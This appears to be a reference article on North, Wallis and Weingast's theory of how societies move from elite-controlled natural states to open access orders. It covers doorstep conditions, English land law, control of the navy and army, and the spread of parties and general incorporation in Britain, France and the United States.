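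In a complex economy, people specialise and depend on one another. A mill may need cotton from one region, coal from another and loans from a bank in the capital, so fighting in any of these places can stop its work. Its profits are also harder to seize than those of a farm or a mine, because they come from skills, contracts and customers that an army cannot easily carry off. King's College London, announcing a talk by Weingast on this work, said that a complex economy raises the cost of fighting and lowers the benefit.

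In the earlier example, a man with a 90 percent chance of winning and no new rivals to fear values fighting at 152 if war reduces the two territories' combined yearly income from 20 to 18. If war would cut it to 10 because trade between them would collapse, fighting is worth only 80 to him. Peace gives him 10 a year, which is worth 100, so he attacks in the first case and leaves his much weaker neighbour alone in the second.

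Natural states have trouble building an economy in which war would disrupt a lot of trade, because they create rents by keeping people out of trades and organisations. Fewer firms form, people specialise less, and they invest less because a war could ruin them. Elites therefore have little trade to lose by fighting, and the prizes stay easy to seize. When a shock changes which elites are strongest, these small losses, poor information and the commitment problem all make it harder for them to reach a new deal. If war breaks out, whoever restores order inherits a simple economy, where he can't rely on the threat of lost trade to keep armed men peaceful. His best way to get peace is to hand out exclusive privileges again.

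Cox and colleagues argue that the important political reforms usually become feasible only once the economy has reached a certain level of specialisation, which it usually cannot reach without those reforms. Small reforms do not break this circle, because they can take away an armed group's rents long before the economy becomes complex enough to deter that group from fighting.

Weingast (2017), in *Adam Smith's Theory of Violence and the Political Economics of Development*, finds the same trap in Smith's account of medieval Europe. Lords used their land to feed soldiers, and fought one another and often the king. Peasants had little reason to produce more than they needed, because a surplus attracted robbers. In Smith's account, the towns escaped by allying with the king against the lords. The king gave them self-government and the right to trade and defend themselves, and they gave him taxes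 and military service. The towns could keep what they earned only because they became stronger than the local lords.

Weingast reports the history as Smith understood it, without claiming that it is accurate. Van Bavel and colleagues, by contrast, found that many medieval communities organised without waiting for a ruler's grant. In both accounts, the towns needed armed strength as well as trade to escape.

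Cox and colleagues report that the median regime in the developing world changes leadership violently once every eight years. In a passage quoted by the blogger Bill Pratt, they put the median gap between violent regime changes at seven years in the poorest half of the world's countries, twelve and a half in the richest developing countries, and sixty in the richest tenth of all countries. This pattern fits a trap that countries leave only after a large change. It would also fit a simpler account in which poverty causes violence, or violence causes poverty, without any threshold.

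### Growing and shrinking economies

A society that keeps renegotiating its basic bargain should have more bad years, and North and colleagues use this to explain why poor countries stay poor. They took yearly income per head for 184 countries from 1950 to 2004 and grouped them by their income in 2000. The table leaves out four rich oil states, and its last column was calculated for this reference from the other figures.

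| Income per head in 2000 | Countries | Years with growth | Average growth in those years | Average fall in other years | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $20,000 | 27 | 84% | 3.88% | 2.33% | +2.9% |
| $15,000 to $20,000 | 12 | 76% | 5.59% | 4.25% | +3.2% |
| $10,000 to $15,000 | 14 | 71% | 5.27% | 4.07% | +2.6% |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 37 | 73% | 5.25% | 4.59% | +2.6% |
| $2,000 to $5,000 | 46 | 66% | 5.39% | 4.75% | +1.9% |
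| $300 to $2,000 | 44 | 56% | 5.37% | 5.38% | +0.6% |

The poorest countries grew faster than the richest in their good years. But they had many more bad years, and their income fell more than twice as fast in those years. Shrinking accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap in average growth between the two groups. Grouping countries by their income near the end of the period exaggerates the pattern somewhat, since countries that shrank often were more likely to finish poor. That bias does not explain, though, why the successful countries did better by avoiding bad years rather than by growing faster in good ones.

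Wallis found much the same in *Governance and Violence*, a background paper for the World Bank's 2017 World Development Report. Across 141 countries between 1950 and 2011, the richest countries' economies shrank in 16 percent of years and the poorest countries' in almost 38 percent. He also used estimates for Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain that reach back to the thirteenth or fourteenth century, and found that before the nineteenth century these economies shrank in about as many years as they grew. How fast they grew in good years was at most weakly correlated with their long-run performance (correlations between −0.09 and 0.26). Wallis concludes that twenty years of growth under a repressive ruler may be only recovery from an earlier fall, and that a fair judgement needs at least forty years.

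He attributes the bad years to how elites enforce their agreements. Suppose that two partners start a business and one does work that the other cannot observe. To show good faith, the partner doing that work signs a note for $50,000, which the other can call in if he feels cheated. The note is useful only if a court will enforce it, and in a natural state the court may simply rule for the more powerful person. A weaker partner can give a note to a stronger one but would never accept one from him.

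Wallis imagines six members of the elite, ranked by power. Each could give a note to any of the other five, which makes 30 possible notes. Without a court, all of them are worthless. A court that always favours the stronger person makes 15 of them work, so even a thoroughly biased court is better than none. But if the six split into two hostile groups of three, each with its own court, only six of the 15 still work. Uncertainty about who ranks above whom does similar damage, because nobody knows whom the court will favour. A quarrel within the elite can therefore shrink the economy even without violence. Under an impersonal rule, all 30 notes would work, and a change in rank would not affect them.

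Economies also shrink for reasons unrelated to elites. When North and colleagues add the four oil states to their richest group, the average fall in bad years rises from 2.33 to 3.49 percent, and they attribute those states' unstable incomes to the price of oil. Many poor countries also depend on a few exports or on the weather, and neither set of figures separates these causes from broken bargains. Wallis treats wars and financial crises, including the two world wars and the Great Depression, as signs that relations among elites have broken down. On that definition almost any bad year could count in favour of the theory, so the figures on shrinking economies are much weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

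## What are the doorstep conditions, and why would elites accept them?

Elites lose a great deal when courts favour whoever is more powerful, as in Wallis's example of the six partners and their thirty promissory notes. They could avoid much of this loss by adopting impersonal rules among themselves, without giving anything to the rest of the population. North, Wallis and Weingast (2009) argue in *The Transition from Limited to Open Access Orders*, a chapter of their book, that the move to open access begins this way, with elites first turning their personal privileges into rights they all hold and only later extending those rights to other people.

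Three conditions allow elites to deal with one another impersonally: rule of law for elites, perpetually lived public and private organisations, and consolidated control of the military. North and colleagues call them doorstep conditions because a society that meets them can go on to open access, but may also stay where it is or turn back. In Europe each condition helped to bring about the next, though North and colleagues do not claim that this order is necessary. A society can meet each condition to varying degrees.

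### Rule of law for elites

Rule of law for elites exists when courts or officials apply binding rules without bias to all members of the elite who have the same standing. The rules themselves need not be fair. A law that lets only freeholders sue in the king's courts can meet the condition if judges treat all freeholders alike, even though it excludes most of the population. The condition benefits elites more when the law divides them into few classes. If each duke has his own set of rights, dukes will have few rights in common even when judges are unbiased.

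English landowners took almost six centuries to become a single class. After the conquest of 1066, William I gave land to his followers in return for military service, and by 1086 about 1,500 tenants in chief held land directly from him. When one of them died, his land went back to the king, who needed capable commanders and could not count on the son to be one. Ownership therefore depended on the king's opinion of the owner.

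Henry I promised in 1100 that heirs could take over their fathers' land for a reasonable payment. By the end of the twelfth century the heirs of lesser landholders inherited immediately, but the king could still hold a tenant in chief's land until the heir had paid. If the heir was a child, the king could control the estate until the heir came of age, a right called wardship.

Kings used wardships to reward supporters. The historian Joel Hurstfield found that the Tudor crown received only about a quarter of what buyers eventually paid for wardships. Most of the rest went to royal officials and friends of the king, who bought wardships cheaply and resold them, often to the child's mother. When a later master of the wardship court cut out many of these middlemen, the court's revenue rose but it lost support in Parliament. A king interested only in revenue would have cut them out much earlier,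 so the case fits the claim that rulers create rents to hold a coalition together.

Powerful lords could also take land from weaker ones. Generations of intermarriage and conditional gifts had left many estates with several plausible claimants. A lord with a weak claim could enter an estate with armed men and, when the owner sued, put pressure on the jury. Parliament passed laws against these practices from the fourteenth century onwards, but they had little effect for about two hundred years. North and colleagues argue that the uncertainty was useful because it let land move, without a full civil war, to lords who were gaining power. Secure ownership would have made the land more productive, but it would also have removed one way of adjusting shares within the coalition.

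Landowners gradually escaped these arrangements. They gave legal title to groups of trustees and replaced individual trustees from time to time, so that no owner's death triggered a payment. Henry VIII and Parliament tried to stop this in 1536 and failed, and in 1540 they let owners leave most of their land by will. Royal judges also developed a quicker way to prove ownership.

In 1660 Parliament abolished the wardship court and converted military landholding into free and common socage, which carried no military duties. From then on, English law had one category of elite landowner, the freeholder, and a manor could be sold regardless of the buyer's power. Smaller owners called copyholders, whose titles rested on the records of a lord's court, had gained protection in the royal courts but not the freeholder's right to vote.

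A common right is easier to defend than a privilege. If a king cancels one duke's special exemption, the other dukes may not care, and some may benefit. But ignoring one freeholder's right to inherit sets a precedent that threatens every freeholder. The condition therefore becomes easier to sustain once elites have reached it, although the English case covers only land. It can still be missing in a fairly rich country such as Mexico. According to research by Stephen Haber and colleagues, cited in the book, Mexican banks owned by powerful people could not get courts to enforce property rights in land clearly enough to support mortgage lending.

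### Organisations that outlive their members

A perpetually lived organisation is one whose existence does not depend on the lives of its members. A corporation qualifies because the law treats it as a person separate from its members, though it can still go bankrupt. A partnership does not, because the partners must form a new one whenever one of them dies or leaves. An organisation that a ruler can dissolve whenever he likes is not perpetually lived either, even if it has lasted for centuries.

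English monarchs created some of the best-known early corporations by granting charters to groups of merchants. They chartered the Russia Company in 1553 and the Virginia Company, founded to settle North America, in 1606. These companies were typical of a natural state because each needed its own charter, its members were often friends of the government, and they got exclusive rights in return for money and sometimes military help.

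A charter is only as good as the next ruler's willingness to honour it. Suppose, in an illustration of this reference's own, that a company earns 10 a year and investors discount future income by 0.9, as the two neighbours did. If the charter is safe, the company is worth 100. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the king will die and his successor will cancel the charter, it is worth

10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 69.

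At 20 percent a year, which might describe a country with frequent coups, it is worth only 36. The king loses as well as the investors, since merchants will pay him less for a charter that may not outlast him. This is why North and colleagues say that only a perpetually lived state can support perpetually lived organisations.

Roman law never solved this problem. The emperor was the source of law, so no law could bind him, and he could dissolve any organisation if he was willing to accept the consequences. Some late medieval kings claimed that God had given them powers they could not give away. If so, a king could take back land that his predecessor had sold.

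Over several centuries, European lawyers and churchmen came to distinguish the king as a mortal man from the king as the holder of an office that never died. The crown's property belonged to the office, and the man could sell it only with the consent of a body that represented the kingdom. Both the office and the representative body had to be permanent, because a ruler can easily break a rule if nobody else has the standing to enforce it.

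The Catholic Church tried something similar when the Council of Constance, which met from 1414, claimed authority over the pope and required general councils to meet regularly. But the popes were responsible for calling the councils, and by mid-century they had stopped calling them.

England found a more durable arrangement after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament removed James II and took responsibility for royal borrowing. Kings could no longer default or cut interest payments without a new law. In less than ten years, government debt rose from about 5 percent of national income to 40 percent. Trust was not the only reason, since England needed to borrow for a long war with France, but lenders had refused earlier kings who also needed money for wars.

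Such changes reached ordinary administration slowly. In the early United States, a state treasurer's accounts and the money in them legally belonged to the treasurer. When a treasurer died or left office, auditors often found the books did not balance, and the state could spend years in court trying to recover the money.

### One army under political control

Consolidated control of the military requires one organisation that commands all the country's military forces, and accepted rules on when it may use them against citizens, including members of the coalition. A later definition, in *‘Natural’ States and the Development of Democracy*, explicitly includes the police. A country in civil war fails this condition by definition, as did feudal Europe, where lords had their own soldiers.

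A professional army and a civilian government are not enough to meet the condition. North and colleagues say that a society lacks political control of its military if any of the following is true:

- A government needs the active support of the armed forces to win or keep office.
- Serving officers hold civilian office, for example as legislators or ministers.
- The military owns significant economic assets that it can buy or sell without civilian consent.
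- The military chooses its own top commanders.

Myanmar clearly fails the tests for political control of the military. The army's 2008 constitution reserves a quarter of the seats in parliament for serving officers, the army controls large business groups, and in 2021 it overthrew the elected government. Other cases are less obvious, and the tests are matters of degree, but North and colleagues think that many countries, perhaps most, lack political control of the military, including some with elected governments.

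Consolidated control of the military is harder to explain than the other two conditions. In most natural states, a general who breaks the bargain has to fear the other armed members of the coalition. Once a single organisation commands every soldier, nobody else has the force to punish it. Elites must therefore have another way to discipline the army, and be confident that it will work, before they give up their own soldiers.

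North and colleagues propose dividing decisions about military force. Commanders decide how to fight, while a separate civilian body, such as a parliament, decides when to fight and how much to spend. The army then depends on money that it cannot raise itself and that its funders can refuse to provide. This works only if there are strong organisations with wealth but no soldiers, since a landowner who is also a general does not need anyone's consent to pay his men.

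Whether elites accept the doorstep conditions also depends on what kind of wealth a country has. Suppose that a general needs 10 a year to pay his troops and is thinking of dismissing parliament. If most of the country's income comes from mines, he might seize 12 a year and manage without parliament. If it comes from trade and bank loans, merchants may hide their goods and lenders may stop lending, so he might collect only 4 and face a mutiny. The power to refuse money restrains him only in the second country, and only while the army needs large numbers of paid people. Automated weapons matter to the theory because they could reduce that need.

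England failed to bring its army under political control in the 1640s and 1650s but succeeded after 1689. In the 1640s Parliament raised an army to fight Charles I. In 1648 that army, angry about unpaid wages as well as politics, expelled the members who opposed it, and in 1653 its commander Oliver Cromwell dismissed those who remained. Parliament's formal power over taxes did not protect it from soldiers who were already in London. But the military regime could not pay its troops reliably either, and it collapsed within two years of Cromwell's death in 1658. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament generally renewed the law on military discipline for only a year at a time.

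### How Britain gained control of its navy

The book's most detailed example of consolidation is the British navy. Towns supplied medieval kings with ships, officers and crews, and as late as the fourteenth century fewer than one ship in ten was royal. In the 1630s Charles I demanded money instead of ships from the towns, without Parliament's consent. The quarrel over this "ship money" was partly about whether the king or Parliament would control the funds for a central navy, and it helped cause the civil war.

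After the revolution of 1688 the English navy was still badly organised. The House of Commons was so angry about the navy's food supplies that it imprisoned the entire board responsible for them in the Tower of London. In 1693 the fleet failed to protect a convoy, and the French captured 92 merchant ships and sold them for 30 million livres, more than the French navy's budget for the previous year.

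Much of the trouble came from reliance on personal credit. Denis Gauden, who organised the navy's food supplies, bought food on his own credit and waited for the government to repay him. In 1665 the navy owed him about £426,000. His superiors found no better solution than to renew his contract and add partners in case he died. New suppliers had little reason to compete, because the navy could not pay everyone on time and the supplier with the best connections would get his money first.

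The navy later began to pay with bills that it redeemed in a fixed order. A supplier who didn't want to wait could sell his bill to an investor for slightly less than its full value. He no longer needed a friend in the navy, and officials could give contracts to several large firms and make them compete. Investors also disciplined the navy without force, because if it paid late, they would offer less for its next bills and its supplies would cost more.

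In 1700 no navy could keep a large fleet at sea for much more than a month, because bad food made the crews ill. In 1759 Admiral Edward Hawke kept his ships off the French coast for about six months. When the French fleet came out in November, he defeated it at Quiberon Bay, which helped stop France from supplying its forces in Canada.

This is good evidence that a navy fights better when it can buy from lasting organisations on impersonal terms. It is weaker evidence about how civilians control armed men, because a fleet cannot easily occupy a capital, so sailors threatened governments less than soldiers did. North and colleagues admit in a footnote that they do not know who the large suppliers were, whether they were formal corporations or what connections they had with the government, so the contracts may have been more personal than the account suggests.

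Many historians would give war a larger role. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built modern states because they had to pay for bigger armies, and that rulers who could not do so lost their wars. North and colleagues accept most of Tilly's facts but point out that European states had competed in war since before the Roman Empire without consolidating their armies. Spain financed an enormous army and navy through personal connections at court, and Russia paid its soldiers with land. Neither developed independent economic organisations that could check the army. War may well have been necessary for consolidation in Britain, France and the Netherlands, but it was not sufficient in Spain or Russia.

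### Control by a single faction and the Soviet exception

A faction can also consolidate force by defeating or disarming everyone else. North and colleagues expect this to produce a tyranny that seldom lasts. Groups without soldiers have no reason to believe the faction's promises, so they will hide their wealth, look for armed allies or, like the dictator's allies in Svolik's account, rebel while they still can.

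North and colleagues name the Soviet Union as an exception, a natural state that did have consolidated control of its military. In *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999), the political scientist Michael Desch likewise calls Russia and the United States former models of military subordination to civilians. North and colleagues do not explain the exception, but the Communist Party's methods are well known. It placed political officers in army units, while the security police watched the officers and had troops of their own. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Roman Kolkowicz's 1967 book about the Soviet military, 80 percent of military personnel belonged to the party or its youth organisation, and the party worried about the army most during changes of leader.

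The Soviet Communist Party had reason to worry about its control of the military. In 1957 Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, helped Nikita Khrushchev defeat rivals in the party leadership, and Khrushchev dismissed him a few months later. In August 1991 the defence minister and the head of the security police joined an attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. It failed after some units refused to act. By the book's tests, Soviet control was good but not complete. The party chose the commanders, but senior officers sat on its Central Committee, and in 1957 Khrushchev needed the army's active support.

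The Soviet Union lasted for about seventy years, and other governments copied its methods successfully. Adam Casey's *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) covers all the dictatorships that a great power sponsored between 1946 and 2010. Support from the United States, Britain or France was not associated with survival, but Soviet clients were less likely to collapse. Casey argues that this is because the Soviet Union helped its clients organise their armies in ways that prevented coups. The Soviet Union may also have chosen clients that were already more durable.

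China still has an army that answers to a Leninist party. Iran's revolutionary government also adapted this model, according to Literary Hub's *Considering the Lessons of the Cold War for the Next Great Power*, by creating the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij militia alongside the regular army, and an organisation to monitor the army's loyalty. Iran thus checks one armed force with another, which is the opposite of consolidation. Sudduth explains in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* that measures to protect a ruler from his own army can leave him more vulnerable to rebels.

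The claim that control by one faction rarely lasts is therefore too broad. It fits a general who seizes power with his own troops better than it fits a large party. A party can give thousands of elites a career and a share of the rents, and Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions such as ruling committees make power-sharing more stable. But this stability did not lead to open access in the Soviet Union, which had no independent organisations that could threaten the party or refuse it money.

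### Why the conditions suit elites

Nobody in eighteenth-century Europe could have planned a move to open access, since no open access society existed to imitate. North and colleagues therefore argue that any explanation must start from a natural state and show that each change suited members of the coalition when they made it, though it could have had results nobody intended.

English land law meets this requirement fairly well. Lords put land into trusts to avoid payments due at death, even though many of them lost money when their own tenants did the same. Royal judges heard copyholders' cases partly because they wanted business that was going to a rival court. Each change made ownership depend less on who the owner was, although nobody was trying to create a general system of secure property.

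Shares in companies gave elites another reason to prefer impersonal rights. North and colleagues point out in the World Bank paper that a share is worth more when its owner can sell it easily. If courts protected only dukes who held shares, a duke could sell only to other dukes, whereas if they protected every shareholder, he could sell to anyone with money. Elites who wanted higher prices for their shares therefore had an interest in protecting the few rich outsiders who might buy them. This explains a small first extension of rights beyond the elite, but not why elites would ever give poor people a vote.

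Consolidating the military is the hardest of the three changes to explain by self-interest, because a lord who gives up his soldiers cannot easily get them back. But private armies are expensive, and each lord's wealth is at risk from all the others. A merchant with no soldiers has to deal mainly with people whose armed patrons are on good terms with his own, but he can trade with everyone if he trusts a single army to stay out of private quarrels. A lord will give up his soldiers only if he already trusts the courts and the body that controls military spending, which is why the other two conditions matter here.

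The argument shares a weakness with many explanations from self-interest. A historian who already knows that elites accepted a change can usually find some way it benefited them. The argument would be more convincing if it also predicted when elites would refuse. The Spanish and Russian cases are a start, but North and colleagues chose them after the fact.

### Fear of revolution as an alternative

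Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave a different account of why elites share power in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their theory, elites concede because the majority could otherwise overthrow them. The majority can usually organise a revolution only at certain moments, such as during an economic crisis. Elites can offer money then, but everyone knows they may stop paying when the danger has passed. Democracy makes the promise believable because it gives the majority lasting control over policy.

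A simplified calculation, again this reference's own, shows why temporary payments sometimes fail. Suppose a revolution would be worth 50 to the poor and elites can afford to pay them 10 a year. The poor discount future income by 0.9, and a chance to revolt comes in a fraction q of years. If elites pay only when they face a threat, their offer at a moment of danger is worth

10 + 0.9 × 10q/(1 − 0.9) = 10 + 90q.

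If revolution is possible in half of all years, the offer is worth 55 and the poor accept it. If it is possible in only one year in ten, the offer is worth 19 and they revolt. Democracy, which pays 10 every year, is worth 100, so elites who fear revolution will concede it. A group that can rarely threaten the elite may therefore win more than one that often can, because the weaker group cannot rely on future threats to keep the payments coming.

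North and colleagues object, as they do to Olson, that the theory treats many actors as one. They argue that elites in a natural state are too divided to decide anything together, and that they fear one another most. Lords took land from other lords, and the Wars of the Roses in the fifteenth century were largely a fight among great landowners. No popular revolution was close when Parliament made land easier to sell in 1290 or let owners leave it by will in 1540. But the objection goes too far, because divided elites did act together in Parliament, including when it passed both of those laws.

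The two theories mostly explain different things. Competition among elites better explains how landowners came to hold equal rights, because the fear theory covers little of the relations within the elite. The fear theory gives a clearer reason for elites to share power with people who have neither land nor shares. Both can also apply at once, since one elite faction may offer rights to outsiders to defeat another. The theories overlap on the later extension of voting rights in Britain, France and the United States, where their predictions differ more sharply.

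Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, later moved the emphasis from a single concession to a continuing contest. In their model, a state controlled by a ruler or elites competes with a civil society of ordinary citizens, and each side can invest in its own strength. States develop the most capacity when neither side wins, more than despotic states that dominate their citizens. This is consistent with North and colleagues' view that an unchecked army is a poor basis for development, but here the check comes from ordinary citizens rather than from the elite organisations that North and colleagues emphasise at the doorstep.

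### Societies that stopped at the doorstep

Meeting the conditions makes it easier for elites to widen access, because they can extend an existing legal category to new people without inventing new rules. It does not force them to do so. According to North and colleagues, Athens, Republican Rome and the city-states of northern Italy appear to have reached the doorstep. Each created the category of citizen, which gave its members the same basic standing whoever they were, but none became an open-access society.

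Rome fits North, Wallis and Weingast's own definitions of the doorstep conditions badly. They say the Romans never solved the problem of perpetual life for organisations, which is one of the three conditions. Republican Rome also lost control of its generals, as Sulla and Caesar showed by marching on the city. Several Italian cities had a similar problem because they relied on hired commanders, one of whom, Francesco Sforza, made himself duke of Milan in 1450. These societies had rule of law for some of their elites but weak control over their armies. It would be more accurate to say that they met one or two of the conditions than that they met all three and went no further.

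Germany is a better example of a society turning back. North and colleagues place it on the doorstep in 1913, two decades before it regressed under the Nazis.

They also suspect that consolidated control of the military has become harder to achieve. In earlier centuries, a state with a weak economy or a disorderly army risked conquest by its neighbours. Since 1945, international rules have largely protected borders, and foreign aid or oil revenue can keep a failing government in office. Many armies in Latin America and Africa have therefore had little role beyond intervening in domestic politics. The World Bank paper names Taiwan, South Korea, West Germany and Finland as exceptions because the Cold War exposed them to external danger. Such danger is not enough by itself, however. South Korea faced one of the most heavily armed enemies in the world, yet its generals seized power in 1961 and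 again in 1979 and 1980.

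## How did Britain, France and the United States extend elite rights more widely?

Britain, France and the United States moved beyond the doorstep through what North, Wallis and Weingast call the transition proper. In this stage, elites turn their personal privileges into rights that all elites share, write those rights into law, and then extend them to more of the population. Western Europe took centuries to reach the doorstep, but on this account the transition proper took only a few decades, and all three countries had largely completed it by 1880.

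North and colleagues trace the change through political parties and business corporations. In 1800 most political thinkers in these countries saw both as threats to good government. By 1880 people could form either without the government's permission.

### Why elites feared parties and corporations

In the eighteenth century, "faction" meant a group with a common interest that tried to control the government, often the followers of one powerful man. Losing to a rival faction could ruin a politician. Under Queen Anne, the Tories imprisoned the Whig politician Robert Walpole. After George I turned to the Whigs in 1714, the Tory leader Viscount Bolingbroke fled to France, and Walpole had Parliament strip him of his title and estates.

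Corporations caused similar alarm because governments could use them to buy support. In 1719 the British government owed £18 million of its £50 million debt to three privileged companies: the Bank of England, the East India Company and the South Sea Company. Many members of Parliament held company shares, government debt or government jobs. After returning to England in the 1720s, Bolingbroke accused Walpole of using these financial ties to destroy Parliament's independence. He was describing what North and colleagues call a natural state.

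Americans shared these fears. In 1790 the treasury secretary, Alexander Hamilton, argued that if all public creditors were paid from one source, they would unite behind the government's finances. James Madison opposed Hamilton's national bank, partly because corporations had so much political influence in Europe, and George Washington warned against parties in his farewell address of 1796. The French revolutionaries went further, and in 1791 they abolished the guilds and banned many associations of workers and employers.

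North and colleagues therefore doubt that open access simply put eighteenth-century ideas into practice. Madison and his contemporaries wanted factions to check one another, but they did not propose to let everybody organise.

### How organised parties became acceptable

The first modern party grew out of the kind of dealing these writers feared. Martin Van Buren's faction in New York changed the state constitution in 1821 so that a bank charter needed a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Only his faction could assemble that majority, so it gave charters to its friends, who paid for its campaigns. Andrew Jackson joined state organisations like this one into the Democratic Party and won the presidency in 1828. After he vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832, his opponents organised the Whig Party.

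Van Buren came to defend competition between parties. After the Federalists collapsed, he saw his own side split into quarrelling factions between 1816 and 1824. He concluded that a party settles its internal disputes only when it must do so to win. A losing party can also accept defeat more easily if it remains free to organise for the next election.

Britain acquired organised parties partly by accident. In 1761 only 41 of the 245 English constituencies held a contested election. The Reform Act of 1832 took seats from 86 small boroughs, gave seats to growing towns such as Manchester, and let copyholders with land worth £10 a year vote. It also required voters to register, so a party could gain seats by getting its supporters onto the list. The Conservative leader Sir Robert Peel noticed this and began organising local registration societies. In 1838 he called registration "a perfectly new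 element of political power". The Whigs had to copy him. Acts in 1867 and 1884 gave many more men the vote.

France took a more violent route. The republicans gave all men the vote in 1848, and that December voters elected Napoleon's nephew, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, president. The constitution barred him from a second term, so in 1851 he sent troops to occupy the National Assembly. His government arrested 27,000 people and transported 10,000 to Algeria and Cayenne. North and colleagues describe a strong norm that the French army should stay out of politics, but that norm did not restrain Bonaparte.

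Napoleon III's empire fell in 1870 during a war with Prussia. In 1877 the conservative president of the new republic, Patrice de MacMahon, dissolved parliament. The republicans won the election that followed, and he gave way instead of risking civil war. When they took full control of the government in 1879, they left their opponents' newspapers and organisations alone. They passed laws protecting the press and public meetings in 1881 and legalised trade unions in 1884.

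### From special charters to registration

A business once needed a special charter from a ruler, a legislature or a council of state to become a corporation. Under general incorporation, officials must register any company that meets published requirements.

In Britain, the Bubble Act of 1720 penalized businesses that acted as corporations without a charter. In principle anybody could ask Parliament for one, but established companies lobbied against newcomers. Parliament received requests for charters from 624 new companies during the boom of 1825 and granted only a few. Most of the people pressing for change were already wealthy, so the dispute was largely within the elite.

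Parliament ended it with the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which a committee under William Gladstone had drafted. Founders registered provisionally, then filed a deed stating the company's purpose, share capital, shareholders, directors and auditors. Once registration was complete, the company could sue in its own name, make contracts, buy land, issue shares and borrow money. The registrar could not reject a company for competing with an existing business or for its founders' political connections. Parliament dealt with banks and railways separately. It did not give ordinary registered companies limited liability, which protects shareholders from the company's debts, until 1855–56.

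North and colleagues report that Britain went from about 700 corporations to 10,000 in twenty years, but actual growth was smaller than these figures suggest. In fourteen months 1,639 companies registered provisionally, but a return to Parliament in 1846 counted 947 registered companies that had existed before the act, many of which were gaining legal recognition. The total of 10,000 also counts new registrations without subtracting companies that failed or never opened.

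French entrepreneurs could already freely form limited partnerships, in which passive investors risked only what they put in. Investors who took part in management became liable for all the firm's debts. A full corporation, the *société anonyme*, needed approval from the Conseil d'État, the government's highest administrative body, which approved only 642 between 1808 and 1867. After Britain introduced limited liability, French firms began registering there. France responded in 1863 with a halfway form that needed no approval but had to follow restrictive rules, and in 1867 it opened the full corporation to anyone who registered. New corporations rose from about 14 a year before the change to 219 a year between 1868 and 1878.

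In the United States, the change happened at the state level. Promoters of banks and canals paid for their charters with fees or shares, which let politicians offer voters public works without higher taxes. In several states this income made up between a fifth and a half of all revenue. States also borrowed heavily for such projects in the 1830s, and by 1842 eight states and the territory of Florida had defaulted. Many voters blamed special privileges, and reformers wanted to stop politicians from selling charters. In Britain and France, by contrast, elites had wanted charters that they could not get. Between 1842 and 1851 twelve American states wrote new constitutions. Eleven of these restricted borrowing and eight required general incorporation laws.

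### Why open entry wears rents away

An example constructed for this reference shows how registration reduces the value of a privilege. Suppose a product's price is 100 minus the number of units sold, each unit costs 20 to make, and running a company costs another 60 a year. A company with an exclusive charter earns most by selling 40 units at 60 each, which leaves a yearly rent of 1,540.

If anyone can register a rival, and each of n companies chooses its output in the light of what the others sell, each earns

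(80/(n + 1))² − 60.

With two companies, each makes a profit of 651, and with nine, each makes only 4. A tenth company would lose money, so no more enter. The price has fallen from 60 to 28, and customers buy 72 units instead of 40.

Innovators lose their rents in the same way. The economist Joseph Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" for the constant replacement of old firms and products by new ones. This process also limits politicians, because a government cannot buy lasting loyalty with a privilege that competitors soon make worthless. Van Buren's friends, by contrast, paid for bank charters because few people could get them.

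Entry does not remove every rent. If running a company cost 800 a year in the example, a second firm would lose money and the monopoly would survive without help from the state. Governments in open access orders also protect some industries. North and colleagues mention agriculture and mid-twentieth-century American airlines as exceptions to their general rule.

### How open access orders control force

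Since competition keeps eroding rents, an open access order cannot rely on them to keep armed groups peaceful. North and colleagues say that it controls force through three elements:

- The political system controls a single, consolidated organisation of military and police forces.
- Institutions and incentives limit how the political system may use that force.
- A party needs broad economic and social support to stay in power, so a government that abuses its control of the military loses office.

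The rules on force must be impersonal and bind both officers and politicians. In 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a celebrated commander who wanted more freedom to run the Korean War. MacArthur went home and the army obeyed his successor.

Open entry supports the third element. A company's owners would hesitate to fund the opposition if the government could dissolve the company. Companies, newspapers and unions that do not need favours from the government can help to replace it. Constitutional limits also help, because people who do not expect to lose their property or freedom after an election have less reason to fight over the result.

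The third element is also the weakest. A ruler who misuses the army loses office only if soldiers and officials obey the people who vote him out. North and colleagues argue that citizens of open access orders share beliefs about their constitution and withdraw support from leaders who break it. On this account, control of force depends on many people being willing to disobey such leaders.

### Slavery, women and empire

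All three countries opened access to parties and companies while denying basic rights to millions of the people they ruled.

| | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised mass parties | 1830s | 1870s to 1900s | 1820s and 1830s |
| Companies formed by registration | 1844 | 1867 | Mostly 1840s and 1850s |
| Abolition of slavery | 1833, in most colonies | 1848 | 1865 |
| Women's right to vote on the same terms as men | 1928 | 1944 | 1920 |

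North and colleagues say that the United States had institutionalised open access by the early 1850s. The 1850 census counted about 3.2 million enslaved people, roughly one in seven of the population, who could not make a legal contract, found a company or form a party. They reply in general terms that open access need not be universal, but that a "sufficiently large" part of the population must be able to form organisations. North and colleagues do not say how large, which makes the claim hard to refute.

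Their treatment of the American South weakens the case further. They cite the balance between free and slave states in the Senate as an example of the credible compromises that open access orders can make. The balance looks more like a natural-state bargain, in which a regional elite with the capacity to fight kept the peace as long as the national government protected the elite's income from slavery. The balance ended in 1850, when California joined as a free state. Eleven years later the southern elite went to war, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the country's bloodiest war. A theory that explains peace by open access should not classify the United States as an open access order just before the Civil War.

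Women were also excluded from more than the vote. Under English common law a married woman generally could not make contracts or own personal property in her own name, so she could not use the 1844 act as her husband could. Parliament changed this mainly through acts of 1870 and 1882.

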